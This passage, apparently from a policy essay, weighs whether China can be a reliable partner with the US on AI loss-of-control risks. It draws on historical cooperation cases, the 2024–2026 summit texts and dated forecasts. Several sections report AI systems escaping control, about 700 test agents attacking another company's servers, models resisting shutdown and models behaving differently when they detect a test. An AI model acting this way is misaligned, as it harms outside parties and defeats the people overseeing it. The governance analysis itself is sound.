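| Climate | Mostly | Low, since each chose its own targets | Partly | Beijing suspended talks in 2022 | China near 20% non-fossil energy in 2024; US emissions about 20% below 2005 |
| Fentanyl | No | Low | Rules yes, enforcement rarely | Beijing suspended work in 2022 but continued through the 2025 tariffs | 16 chemicals under export licence; deaths down by nearly half, for disputed reasons |
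| Disease | Yes | Low in calm years, high in an outbreak | Hardly | Collapsed in 2020 | Same-day data in 2013; late warning in 2019 |
| Nuclear security | Only after persuasion | Some risk of spying | At sites both sides visited | Weapons laboratories broke off in 1999, civilian institutes later resumed | 11 facilities secured before 2008; one training centre |
| Ozone layer | Yes | Low, with a fund to help pay | Yes, near monitoring stations | Continued | CFC-11 from eastern China cut by two-thirds from its height |

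Shared fear explains less of the cooperation in this table than proponents might expect. Fear was strong after SARS, but it did not lead to a prompt warning about COVID-19 in 2019. Beijing acted on fentanyl without sharing the fear, because it could get something in return. In nuclear security, some of the fear resulted from cooperation, as Chinese experts came to take terrorism more seriously by working with Americans.

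Two other factors seem to matter more. Cooperation lasted longest where outsiders could detect a breach without the Chinese government's permission. It was also safer inside a global treaty than in a bilateral channel, which either government can close to punish the other over an unrelated dispute. China did this again in 2024, when it suspended nuclear talks over American arms sales to Taiwan, according to a Washington Post report cited in Kurdistan24's *U.S. Alleges China Conducted Secret Nuclear Test as Arms-Control Pact Expires*. Five cases are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern should worry anyone who wants AI safety to depend on a single US–China dialogue.

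### When the danger is also the prize

In all five cases, the two governments could reduce the danger without giving up anything central to their rivalry. Nobody expected making CFC-11 to bring a major strategic advantage, and chemists had found substitutes. Banning a drug precursor does China little harm, and the United States loses nothing when China secures its radioactive waste.

AI is different because the systems people might lose control of are also the ones both governments most want. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Lonergan recalls, and China's five-year plan calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Limiting the most capable models would therefore require a sacrifice from each side that the ozone treaty did not. AI training also releases no gas that a monitoring station in South Korea could trace to Shandong.

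Cooperation between the nuclear laboratories is the closest parallel to AI, because knowledge about nuclear safety was closely related to knowledge about weapons. When Hecker's predecessor Harold Agnew visited China's test site in the early 1980s, Chinese specialists asked for the technology behind permissive action links, the locks that stop unauthorized people from setting off a warhead. The locks would have made Americans safer too. Agnew favoured sharing the technology but couldn't persuade the US government. Officials deciding whether to share a method for controlling AI would face much the same choice, with the added problem that a more controllable model is also more useful.

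### How the analogies mislead

Citing only some of the cases can make US–China cooperation look reliable (CFC-11 and the Beijing training centre) or hopeless (COVID-19 and the Cox Report). Even the full list of five is selective, because it includes only dangers on which the two countries worked together.

The most relevant omission is limits on nuclear weapons, because the weapons that create the danger are also what each country wants. No treaty between the two countries caps their arsenals. Hecker puts China's at perhaps 600 warheads and the American inventory at about 5,200, and China refuses three-way talks with the United States and Russia because "one should not ask the restrained to do more". Beijing could make the same argument about AI as long as it is behind. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that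 agreement does not limit either arsenal.

Proponents can point to one partial exception. In 1996 China signed the treaty banning nuclear tests, although it had conducted only 45 or 46 and the United States 1,054. It thereby accepted a permanent disadvantage in test data, which Hecker thinks still limits the sophistication of Chinese warheads. So Beijing can accept a limit while it is behind. But neither country has ratified the treaty, and Washington now alleges that China has secretly conducted very small tests. China also signed only after completing a series of tests that helped it design smaller and safer warheads. If it approached AI the same way, it might accept a limit only after building the systems it considered essential.

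Analogies also mislead when people credit cooperation with everything that happened afterwards. Suppose a country cuts a pollutant by 10% after signing an agreement, but would have cut it by 8% anyway. The agreement added only 2 percentage points, though its supporters will usually claim the full 10% cut. It is easy to make this mistake about China's clean energy and the fall in American overdose deaths. The CFC-11 case is more convincing because emissions rose, scientists exposed them, and they fell soon afterwards in the provinces the scientists had identified.

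### What interrupted cooperation can still do

Proponents reasonably reply that cooperation doesn't have to be complete or permanent to reduce a danger. The radiation sources that China removed before the Olympics were out of terrorists' reach whatever happened to relations afterwards, and the H7N9 data helped vaccine researchers even though the next warning came late. Counting every suspension as a failure ignores the years of useful work before it.

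Contact also lets each side see what the other is doing. Hecker says the end of the laboratory exchanges cost Americans one of their few ways to learn about China's weapons programme, which advanced anyway. Jeannette Chu, a former export-control official at the US embassy in Beijing, makes the same case for AI talks in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). She values the talks even if they produce no agreement, because they would show Washington where China is succeeding and failing. But she also mentions using them to learn about Chinese vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, which gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible.

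The reply works best for measures whose benefits outlast good relations. If Chinese and American engineers develop a better test for models that resist shutdown, both countries can keep using it after a quarrel over Taiwan. A ceiling on training is worth much less once one side withdraws, because the other can resume within weeks and may race harder to make up for lost time. The historical record therefore supports exchanging warnings and testing methods while relations are good enough to allow it, but gives very little reason to expect the two governments to keep a limit on AI through their next crisis.

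## Examine what the two governments agreed from 2024 to 2026

The two governments' agreements about AI itself are more direct evidence than their record on fentanyl or the ozone layer. By early December 2026 they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They had not agreed to limit what anyone builds, and had published almost nothing about how the warnings would work.

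### From Geneva to Shenzhen

| Date | Step | Grade of partnership |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Officials discuss AI risks in Geneva | Talks |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi pledge human control over the use of nuclear weapons | None of the four, since it concerns how weapons are used |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to hold a government dialogue on AI | A promise of talks |
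| 20 September 2026 | Senior officials discuss AI in New York | Talks |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi set up the dialogue in Washington and agree on an incident channel | Talks, and incident warnings in principle |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen | Talks |

Biden and Xi agreed to the Geneva talks in November 2023, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). Officials met six months later. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, report that the two sides agreed to discuss their concerns and share their domestic approaches, particularly on the safety of advanced systems. This focus is close to what the scientists worry about. The exchange then stalled, and the next formal AI dialogue took place 28 months later.

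At Biden's last meeting with Xi, in Lima, the two leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the pledge in their accounts of the meeting. Neither government had announced any plan to hand that decision to AI, so the pledge required little of them, and neither can check whether the other is keeping it. Han and Yang (2024) reported for Xinhua that Xi also named AI, alongside climate change, as a global challenge that required the two countries to cooperate.

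Chinese experts were asking for new talks well before Trump's visit in May 2026. Concordia AI's newsletter reports that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the government dialogue to resume at Davos in January, and that Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in Munich a month later. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry announced the presidents' agreement on 19 May. The White House published its own fact sheet on 17 May, with a title about "historic deals" for workers, farmers and industry.

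The New York talks, led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, were also mainly about trade. China's commerce ministry said they included the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations, according to the state broadcaster CCTV (2026). The talks also covered tariff cuts, two new boards for trade and investment, and an extension of earlier trade arrangements. They lasted eight hours, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, but neither side has said how much of that time was spent on AI. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short, so the two sides had left specific issues for November.

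Placing AI within the trade consultations brings senior leaders and a regular schedule, both of which the Geneva talks lacked. But a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt the talks on AI, much as Pelosi's visit to Taiwan interrupted the talks on climate.

### The September texts line by line

The White House published its account of the Washington summit late on Friday, 25 September. Kelly and colleagues wrote that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but they did so a few hours before that account appeared. China published its version on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the main lines of both in English.

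| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
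| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two versions are close enough to show that officials negotiated the wording. The phrase "by November" would have allowed an earlier meeting. A Chinese-language report by the Russian news agency Sputnik (2026) translated it as "before November", but nothing suggests that the governments disagreed about the date.

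The three sentences on AI in the Chinese text, which Huxiu reproduces, do not mention human control or misuse, and neither do the matching American lines. Xi had raised human control with Trump on 24 September and proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to Sputnik. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking. The Americans may have refused such wording, or Xi may not have asked for it in the text.

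### What "super intelligence" means here

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind, while AI researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. Trump announced the change at the United Nations on 22 September. According to Huxiu, he made it because he thought "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. The order he signed a week later made the new term official.

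An "SI incident" can therefore be a chatbot's mistake, and the dialogue's name isn't evidence that Washington worries about systems that exceed human ability. If the administration had kept the old term, the same officials would have announced an "AI Dialogue" with the same agenda.

The White House also said that both presidents had agreed to use the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects" the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), and China's own text kept "AI".

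The Chinese wording about human control is slightly better evidence of concern, because it at least describes the problem. In Shenzhen, Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But Chinese officials have used almost the same words since 2021. The published accounts of the two autumn meetings do not record Xi using *shikong*, the more specific word for "loss of control" that he had used in July.

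### Whether the November dialogue took place

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". Such an exchange would reach the third grade, shared testing methods.

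It is unclear whether a separate session of the dialogue took place. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Reuters' report of Bessent's remarks on his return mentions one. As late as 24 November, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) wrote in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* only that the next round was set for that month. Officials may have met without publicity, counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange, or delayed the session. Without a list of participants or a published result, neither proponents nor sceptics can cite a November session, or its cancellation, as evidence.

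Xinhua reported that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which could include AI. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Humans in military decisions

The most specific result reported from Shenzhen was the agreement on military AI. The American version comes from Bessent's CNBC interview on 20 November, which AsiaOne quotes at length. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

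These are different rules. A program that chooses one target during a battle makes a military decision but doesn't launch a major operation, so the first rule would cover it and the others might not. "Involved" is vague, because it could describe a commander who studies the evidence or an operator who has ten seconds to press a button.

Xinhua's account has only the general line about human control, which doesn't mention the armed forces. Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described, but the Chinese wording wouldn't commit him to it. The 2024 nuclear pledge is narrower but firmer, because both governments put it in writing.

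The claim that Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI in Shenzhen deserves little weight until an official text appears. The phrase is in neither Xinhua's account nor the remarks by Bessent that Reuters reported. Reuters mentions "other safeguards" alongside human involvement but does not describe them.

### The Chinese ship

Two days before the New York talks, CNN reported that an intelligence error involving AI had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, it happened in the Middle East earlier in 2026, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report prepared with the help of AI indicated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components, and American forces got ready to intercept it. Huxiu adds that aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled when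 a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources. Huxiu notes that the Pentagon declined to comment and that China's foreign ministry said it didn't know about the matter. Among the retellings, The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) blames an analyst for misidentifying the cargo, while Huxiu blames a chatbot. Both could be right if the analyst accepted what the chatbot wrote.

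The danger here came from people trusting a bad answer while two nuclear powers were operating close to each other, not from a loss of control over the AI system. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the system resisted correction, and one sceptical reader was enough to stop the operation.

The incident channel would probably not have helped before a boarding. Until the senior analyst spoke up, American officials thought they had found a weapons shipment, so they wouldn't have known there was an AI incident to report. A call afterwards could have helped calm Beijing. Bessent's military rule wouldn't have prevented the error either, because people were involved throughout. The presidents' agreement in Washington to speed up work on military crisis communications, reported by CBS News, is a more suitable remedy.

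### Which fear drove the talks

The Huxiu article suggests that the ship explains the channel. It notes that CNN's report on 18 September was followed by the talks on 20 September and the agreed text on 26 September, but acknowledges that neither government has linked the ship to the channel. The dates are weak evidence, because the presidents had promised in May to hold a dialogue and governments rarely arrange high-level trade talks in two days. But American officials presumably knew about the near miss long before CNN did, so it could have influenced them earlier.

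Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, has given several reasons for them. On 21 September he said the two sides hoped to reach a common view of major AI risks such as runaway agents, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). This refers directly to loss of control. In November he spoke of guarding against shared risks and preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems". After Shenzhen he said that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He has therefore expressed fear of runaway AI, accidental conflict and China's own AI, and the last of these is a reason to race.

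On the Chinese side, the clearest reference to loss of control comes from Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. After the two governments had agreed on the channel, it suggested three subjects for November:

- **Grading risks.** The two sides would decide what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to serious loss of control.
- **Reporting incidents.** They would settle which events to report, how quickly and with what information. The examples are models that escape or that people can no longer control.
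- **Wider participation.** China would take a full part in discussions of AI governance, and more countries would have a say.

This agenda is close to what the IDAIS scientists asked for in Venice. But a text from a state-media account ranks low among official texts, since the account can suggest ideas that no ministry has adopted. The account says it spoke to a former OpenAI engineer, a California state senator and participants in Track 2 talks, so some of the concern may have come from the same bridging organizations and foreign experts that Western readers already rely on.

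By contrast, another state-media commentary, published by China Economic Net (2026) on 1 October, welcomed the dialogue and listed the spreading risks of AI as false information, privacy leaks, biased algorithms and malicious use. The list did not include loss of control, although the commentary called for AI to remain under human control, as official texts usually do. It also criticized countries that guard against each other and build technological barriers. The foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

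Fear of losing control of AI was therefore one of several motives, and probably not the main one. Fear of an accidental clash explains the channel and the military rule at least as well. Both governments also wanted a calm relationship while they negotiated over tariffs, and a dialogue on AI gave them something to announce.

### What the incident channel still lacks

Hours after the White House announced the agreement, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the hotline or what each side would tell the other. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had called the hotline conceptual, according to Huxiu. China's own text includes the hotline, as does Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Huxiu therefore goes too far in treating the foreign ministry's initial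 response, which told reporters to ask the relevant department, as a sign that Beijing had accepted the dialogue but not the hotline. But the two governments have published no rules for the hotline, and at least four matters are undefined.

According to American press reports cited by Huxiu, the channel is for incidents that could seriously threaten national security, such as sabotage by runaway AI, help with weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical facilities. Some threshold is necessary because there are too many incidents for officials to call each other about every one. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British group, had recorded 1,664 incidents of AI systems escaping control by 9 August 2026, including 306 in July, or about ten a day. But the September texts don't specify who decides whether an incident is serious enough. Huxiu's article suggests that Beijing is wary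 of letting Washington write the definition alone.

The texts don't name an office on either side to take calls. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He lead the talks, but neither will be on duty overnight. The official who takes the call will need to understand a technical report and know whom to alert.

**Duties after an alert.** Neither government has promised to call within a set time, to share particular information or to answer questions. Yuyuan Tantian wants rules that cover all reporting requirements, including consequences for a side that fails to report. Such rules would be much stricter than a voluntary hotline, and the Trump administration has shown no interest in anything like them.

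For verification, each government would depend on what the other chose to report. Inspectors can count warheads, but outsiders usually can't tell what happened on a company's servers. Huxiu notes that companies also treat their code as a trade secret.

The OpenAI incident of July 2026 shows why these gaps matter. According to Huxiu, about 700 of the company's test agents reached the internet and attacked servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under Yuyuan Tantian's proposal, Washington would have had to report this because the agents escaped. Under a test of serious threats to national security, American officials could have decided that an attack by one private company's agents on another company did not concern China, and each government could say it had kept the September agreement.

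Jerry McNerney, the senator who spoke to Yuyuan Tantian, suggested that California could move first and build trust while Washington moves slowly. But the incident reports the state collects would reach Beijing through the channel only if federal officials passed them on.

### A test passed, or cheap diplomacy

Proponents can say that 2026 was the first real test of their argument and that both governments passed. Trump and Xi promised a dialogue in May, and their officials held one in September even though the two countries were arguing over distillation and chips. China then agreed to a channel that might one day require it to admit an embarrassing failure. CBS News reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued its working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition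 and Cooperation* (2026) had already credited the May summit with making the handling of AI more pragmatic.

Sceptics can reply that both presidents got favourable headlines but neither government has given anything up. According to Huxiu, the American trade representative kept chip export controls off the agenda in New York. The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026) reports that, on the morning of the talks, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". Sceptics can add that the Geneva talks had also looked like the start of cooperation.

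The sceptics are right that the agreements required little of either government, so they are weak evidence that either one fears losing control of AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that Beijing had an 80% chance of accepting such a channel if its leaders had this fear and a 65% chance if they only wanted stable relations. A reader who thought the fear 50% likely before the agreement would then think it about 55% likely. The same reasoning applies to Washington.

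But the sceptics' point matters less to whether China is a viable partner for warnings, because a warning system is supposed to require little of either government. It matters more whether officials finish building the system and use it when doing so is awkward. Neither government was publicly known to have used the channel by early December. Abiri calls the agreement a good first step, but points out that incident reports only help after something has gone wrong. He thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, and says that an idea that has become US policy stands in the way. China has no compulsory test for loss of control either, so each government would have to require more of its own companies before it could offer the other much.

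## Write down predictions that could prove the argument wrong

Both sides can explain almost everything that has happened, including Beijing's agreement to the incident channel. If both wrote down now what they expect by the end of 2028, each would find it harder to reinterpret events afterwards.

### What makes a good test

The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts, require precise definitions, a date, an authoritative source and a plan for odd cases. They also recommend a test devised by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which a question passes only if someone who can see the future could say for certain whether the event happened. "Will China take AI safety seriously by 2028?" fails because that person would still have to ask what "seriously" means.

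The predicted outcome must also be much more likely if one view is true than if the other is. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a guide for intelligence analysts, calls this "diagnosticity". The prediction "China will attend more meetings on AI safety" has almost no diagnosticity. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, lists reasons why either government might want to talk without acting: to have something to announce, to look responsible, or to delay binding rules. If the chance of more meetings is 95% when Beijing is a serious partner and 90% when it isn't, seeing more meetings would raise a 50% belief that Beijing is serious to only about 51%.

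Requiring a public source creates a problem, because the Party-state is secretive. In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) asked skilled forecasters whether each country would build neural networks into its nuclear command systems by 2028. One forecaster put the chance at 70% for China and 60% for the United States, but saw only a 15% chance that the public would learn of a Chinese step, against 35% for an American one. The chance of a publicly known step was therefore about 10% for China and 21% for the United States, so anyone who relied on news reports would probably have picked the wrong country.

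### Ten predictions for 2027 and 2028

The table compares two views. On the "viable partner" view, China's leaders fear losing control of AI and would keep an agreement on incident warnings and shared tests, and perhaps eventually one on limits. On the "words only" view, they talk about the danger but would not give anything up because of it. All the percentages are invented, and readers should replace them with their own before the results come in. Each deadline is the end of the year.

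| Claim | Prediction | Public source | "Viable partner" expects | "Words only" expects | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2028: an anonymous survey of AI authors at Chinese institutions finds a median chance of at least 5% that AI causes human extinction or something as bad | Published survey | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2027: the chief executive or chief scientist of Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek signs a call for compulsory loss-of-control tests | The signed text | 30% | 15% | 2 | 0.82 |
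| 2 | 2027: the Central Committee or State Council names loss of control of AI systems as a danger and makes a particular ministry responsible for preventing it | Official Chinese text | 50% | 25% | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2027: CnAISDA gets its own budget and staff to test Chinese models | CnAISDA or government notice | 40% | 20% | 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2028: a binding Chinese rule requires loss-of-control tests before release | The rule | 50% | 10% | 5 | 0.56 |
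| 3 | 2028: a Chinese developer delays a model by at least 30 days and cites a failed loss-of-control test | Company or regulator | 30% | 10% | 3 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 2027: both governments publish the same alert threshold for the incident channel | Both governments' websites | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 2028: Beijing uses the channel to warn Washington about a Chinese model | Either government | 40% | 10% | 4 | 0.67 |
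| 4 | 2028: state-backed institutes from both countries run one loss-of-control test on the same model and publish the result together | The joint report | 30% | 10% | 3 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 2028: China lets a foreign or international body check a limit on its AI development | The agreement and the body's report | 10% | 2% | 5 | 0.92 |

The last two columns are likelihood ratios, and the final one compares the chances that the event doesn't happen. If nobody runs the survey, the first prediction is void.

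The two predictions about experts are the least useful for distinguishing the views, because a sceptic can easily accept that Chinese scientists are frightened. The prediction about CnAISDA follows a suggestion in AI Frontiers that giving CnAISDA a larger role within China would be stronger evidence that the country's leaders are paying attention to these risks.

A binding rule would be the best single piece of evidence for claim 3, but only if it names behaviour such as self-copying or resistance to shutdown. The prediction-site question *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* (Manifold) counts duties such as safety evaluations, incident reporting and access controls. That definition is too broad for China because it would include duties unrelated to loss of control. A general demand for "human control" shouldn't count either, because the phrase in China effectively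 means control by key Party bodies, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

A delayed release also needs a stated reason, because Beijing could hold back a model's weights to protect Chinese technology, and from outside this would look much like caution. Chatham House cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models' weights. Tech Policy Press infers from the open releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials didn't think the risk was unacceptable, since they could have blocked the releases.

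ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a scenario in which Zhipu posts the weights of a future model, as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos, within hours of announcing it. If this happened after a Chinese state laboratory had found that the model resisted shutdown, and no official tried to stop the release, it would be strong evidence against claim 3.

Beijing may already have had something to warn about. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models that acted outside the intended scope of safety tests in summer 2026. But China's record with hotlines is poor. In 2023, during the crisis over an alleged Chinese spy balloon, the US defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a line set up for such moments, and according to Kimmel the Chinese military did not connect the call. A warning could also stay secret, which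 makes the absence of news weaker evidence, though a confirmed warning would still be strong evidence.

A joint test must involve more than an exchange of documents, because the two governments already plan to share best practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that testing whether models can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons could leak sensitive information, and that a partner could plant a backdoor in shared infrastructure. Loss-of-control tests look more promising. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Sheehan suggests technical exchanges on these tests and on models that behave differently when they detect a test.

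Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had negotiated with China, and six people involved in unofficial talks or AI safety, to rate twelve topics for an official dialogue. The former officials gave only two a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The samples are small and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the gap suggests that proponents should ask a former negotiator to review their probability estimates.

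Published odds also need checking. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) displays a 25% chance that the two governments will commit to a shared benchmark by the end of 2027. But an automated system wrote the question, nobody had traded on it, and the explanation underneath puts the chance at 7%. The question's criteria are better than its odds, because they require a named set of tests and count two near-identical government statements issued within 24 hours as a joint one.

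### A worked update

Suppose a reader starts by thinking the two views are equally likely. Suppose also that by the end of 2028 the governments have published an alert threshold and their institutes have tested a model together, but China has no binding rule on loss-of-control tests.

| Result | Ratio | Odds for "viable partner" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Threshold published | 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
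| Joint test held | 3 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| No binding rule | 0.56 | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |

The two successes probably aren't independent, since improved relations could produce both. Lowering the ratio for the joint test from 3 to 1.5 makes the final odds about 1.7 to 1, a probability of 62.5%. A similar reduction applies when several results come from the same summit.

Neither view would describe the result well if China adopted the binding rule and delayed a dangerous model but refused all joint work. That result would fit Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the danger on its own. A reader who sees results like this should add a third view rather than settle on a midpoint between the first two.

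### When Washington walks away

Any of the predictions under claim 4 can fail because of the United States. Trump could cancel the dialogue, or his officials could refuse to publish a threshold. The United States also proposed the warning system, and *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Beijing had not yet accepted it on 21 September. China agreed to it within the week. If the threshold never appears, it will matter which government offered a draft and which one didn't reply.

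Forecasters use conditional questions when a prediction depends on another event. Metaculus asks for the probability of a "child" event if a "parent" event happens and if it doesn't, then cancels the forecast whose condition wasn't met. In its *US-China AI Treaty?* question, the parent event was an American ban or forced sale of TikTok. Forecasters gave a treaty a 1% chance if that happened and a 5% chance if it didn't. The condition came true, so Metaculus scored the 1% forecast and cancelled the 5% one.

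Here the parent event is that Washington stays in. The definition has to come first: American officials attend the scheduled sessions, name an office to take incident calls and do not withdraw from what they agreed in September. The percentages under claim 4 all assume this. Four rules then cover most cases:

- If Washington breaks one of these conditions first, the affected predictions are void and their ratio is 1.
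- If Beijing suspends the AI talks over Taiwan or tariffs, the predictions it blocks count as failures, because a partner that stops sharing warnings during a quarrel isn't viable for warnings.
- If Washington adds chip controls but keeps its AI commitments, it has not walked away.
- If nobody can tell who caused a failure, the failure counts for less.

Proponents will dislike the third rule because chip controls give Beijing a real grievance. But the two governments will always have grievances, so an agreement that works only when they have none would be of little use.

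To put the last rule into numbers, suppose Washington has a 50% chance of walking away whichever view of China is right. The chance of a joint test then falls from 30% to 15% on the "viable partner" view and from 10% to 5% on the "words only" view. The ratio for a success is still 3. The ratio for an unexplained failure moves closer to 1, from 0.78 to 0.89. Such a failure is weaker evidence because it may have had nothing to do with China.

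Blame is often hard to assign. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, concerns about surveillance technology, disinformation and human rights came up, and the Chinese side objected strongly to chip controls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that the foreign ministry's North America department led for China, and that Beijing seemed to treat the talks partly as a way to steady the relationship. Either side could say the other hadn't come to discuss AI safety.

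Proponents could abuse these rules by blaming Trump for every failed prediction. The predictions under claim 3 limit that, because China can require tests or hold back a model whatever the US government does. A proponent who has voided every result under claim 4 would still have to explain a failed prediction under claim 3.

### How earlier forecasts did

Some hopeful forecasts from 2023–2025 came partly true. According to AI Frontiers, many observers expected after the Third Plenum in July 2024 that China would create a safety institute to test models at home. China launched CnAISDA seven months later, but mainly to represent it abroad. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* did better, although it was a survey of existing bodies and not a forecast. It listed the Chinese organizations that did work similar to that of the British and American institutes, and the list included most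 of CnAISDA's eventual members.

A week after the Geneva talks, Harjani (2024) suggested in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* that later talks could take up human control of nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi agreed on such control in November, so he picked the right subject, though he said only that it could happen.

The essay *It's Time to Move Past AI Nationalism* made the bolder forecast that 2025 would bring "a shift back in the direction of cooperation and diplomacy", and that the French AI summit would be part of it. The United States refused to sign that summit's statement, and the next official US–China dialogue on AI didn't come until September 2026. The forecast was wrong about 2025 and only partly right even with an extra year.

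In April 2025, Brundage and Werner argued in *America First Meets Safety First* that Trump could make his name by striking an "AI deal" with China. He has since agreed to a dialogue and a warning channel, which is more than his administration's early statements suggested, but not to any limit on AI development. Whether that counts as a deal depends on the definition, so a prediction should define the word in advance. Sheehan and Singer expected in 2025 that China would turn its safety framework into binding standards much faster than the United States would. That prediction is still unresolved for standards on loss of control.

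Some statements can't be scored as predictions. The introduction to a May 2024 interview with Concordia AI's staff called international coordination "quite possible", which no later event could prove wrong.

Dated forecasts by named sceptics are harder to find, but in autumn 2024 sceptics would naturally have predicted that Beijing would keep avoiding commitments on military AI. That September, about 60 countries at a summit in Seoul promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control, and China did not sign (GZERO Media, 2024). Anyone who expected China to keep refusing was wrong within ten weeks, when it reached an agreement with Biden after what GZERO Media described as months of reported resistance.

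Sceptics did better on treaties. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* gave a 1% chance that both countries would be in one by the start of 2025, and they weren't. The Brier score, a common way to score such forecasts, squares the gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no), so a perfect score is 0. The 1% forecast scores 0.0001, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. But the question was easy, since almost nobody expected a treaty within months.

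The longer forecasts are still open, and they vary a good deal with the wording. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* gave a 35% chance that the US and China would both sign such a treaty by 2030, from only 19 forecasters. In July 2025, Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) gave a 19% chance that both would be party to one by 2030. The forecasters may have been thinking of the nuclear test ban, which both governments signed but never ratified.
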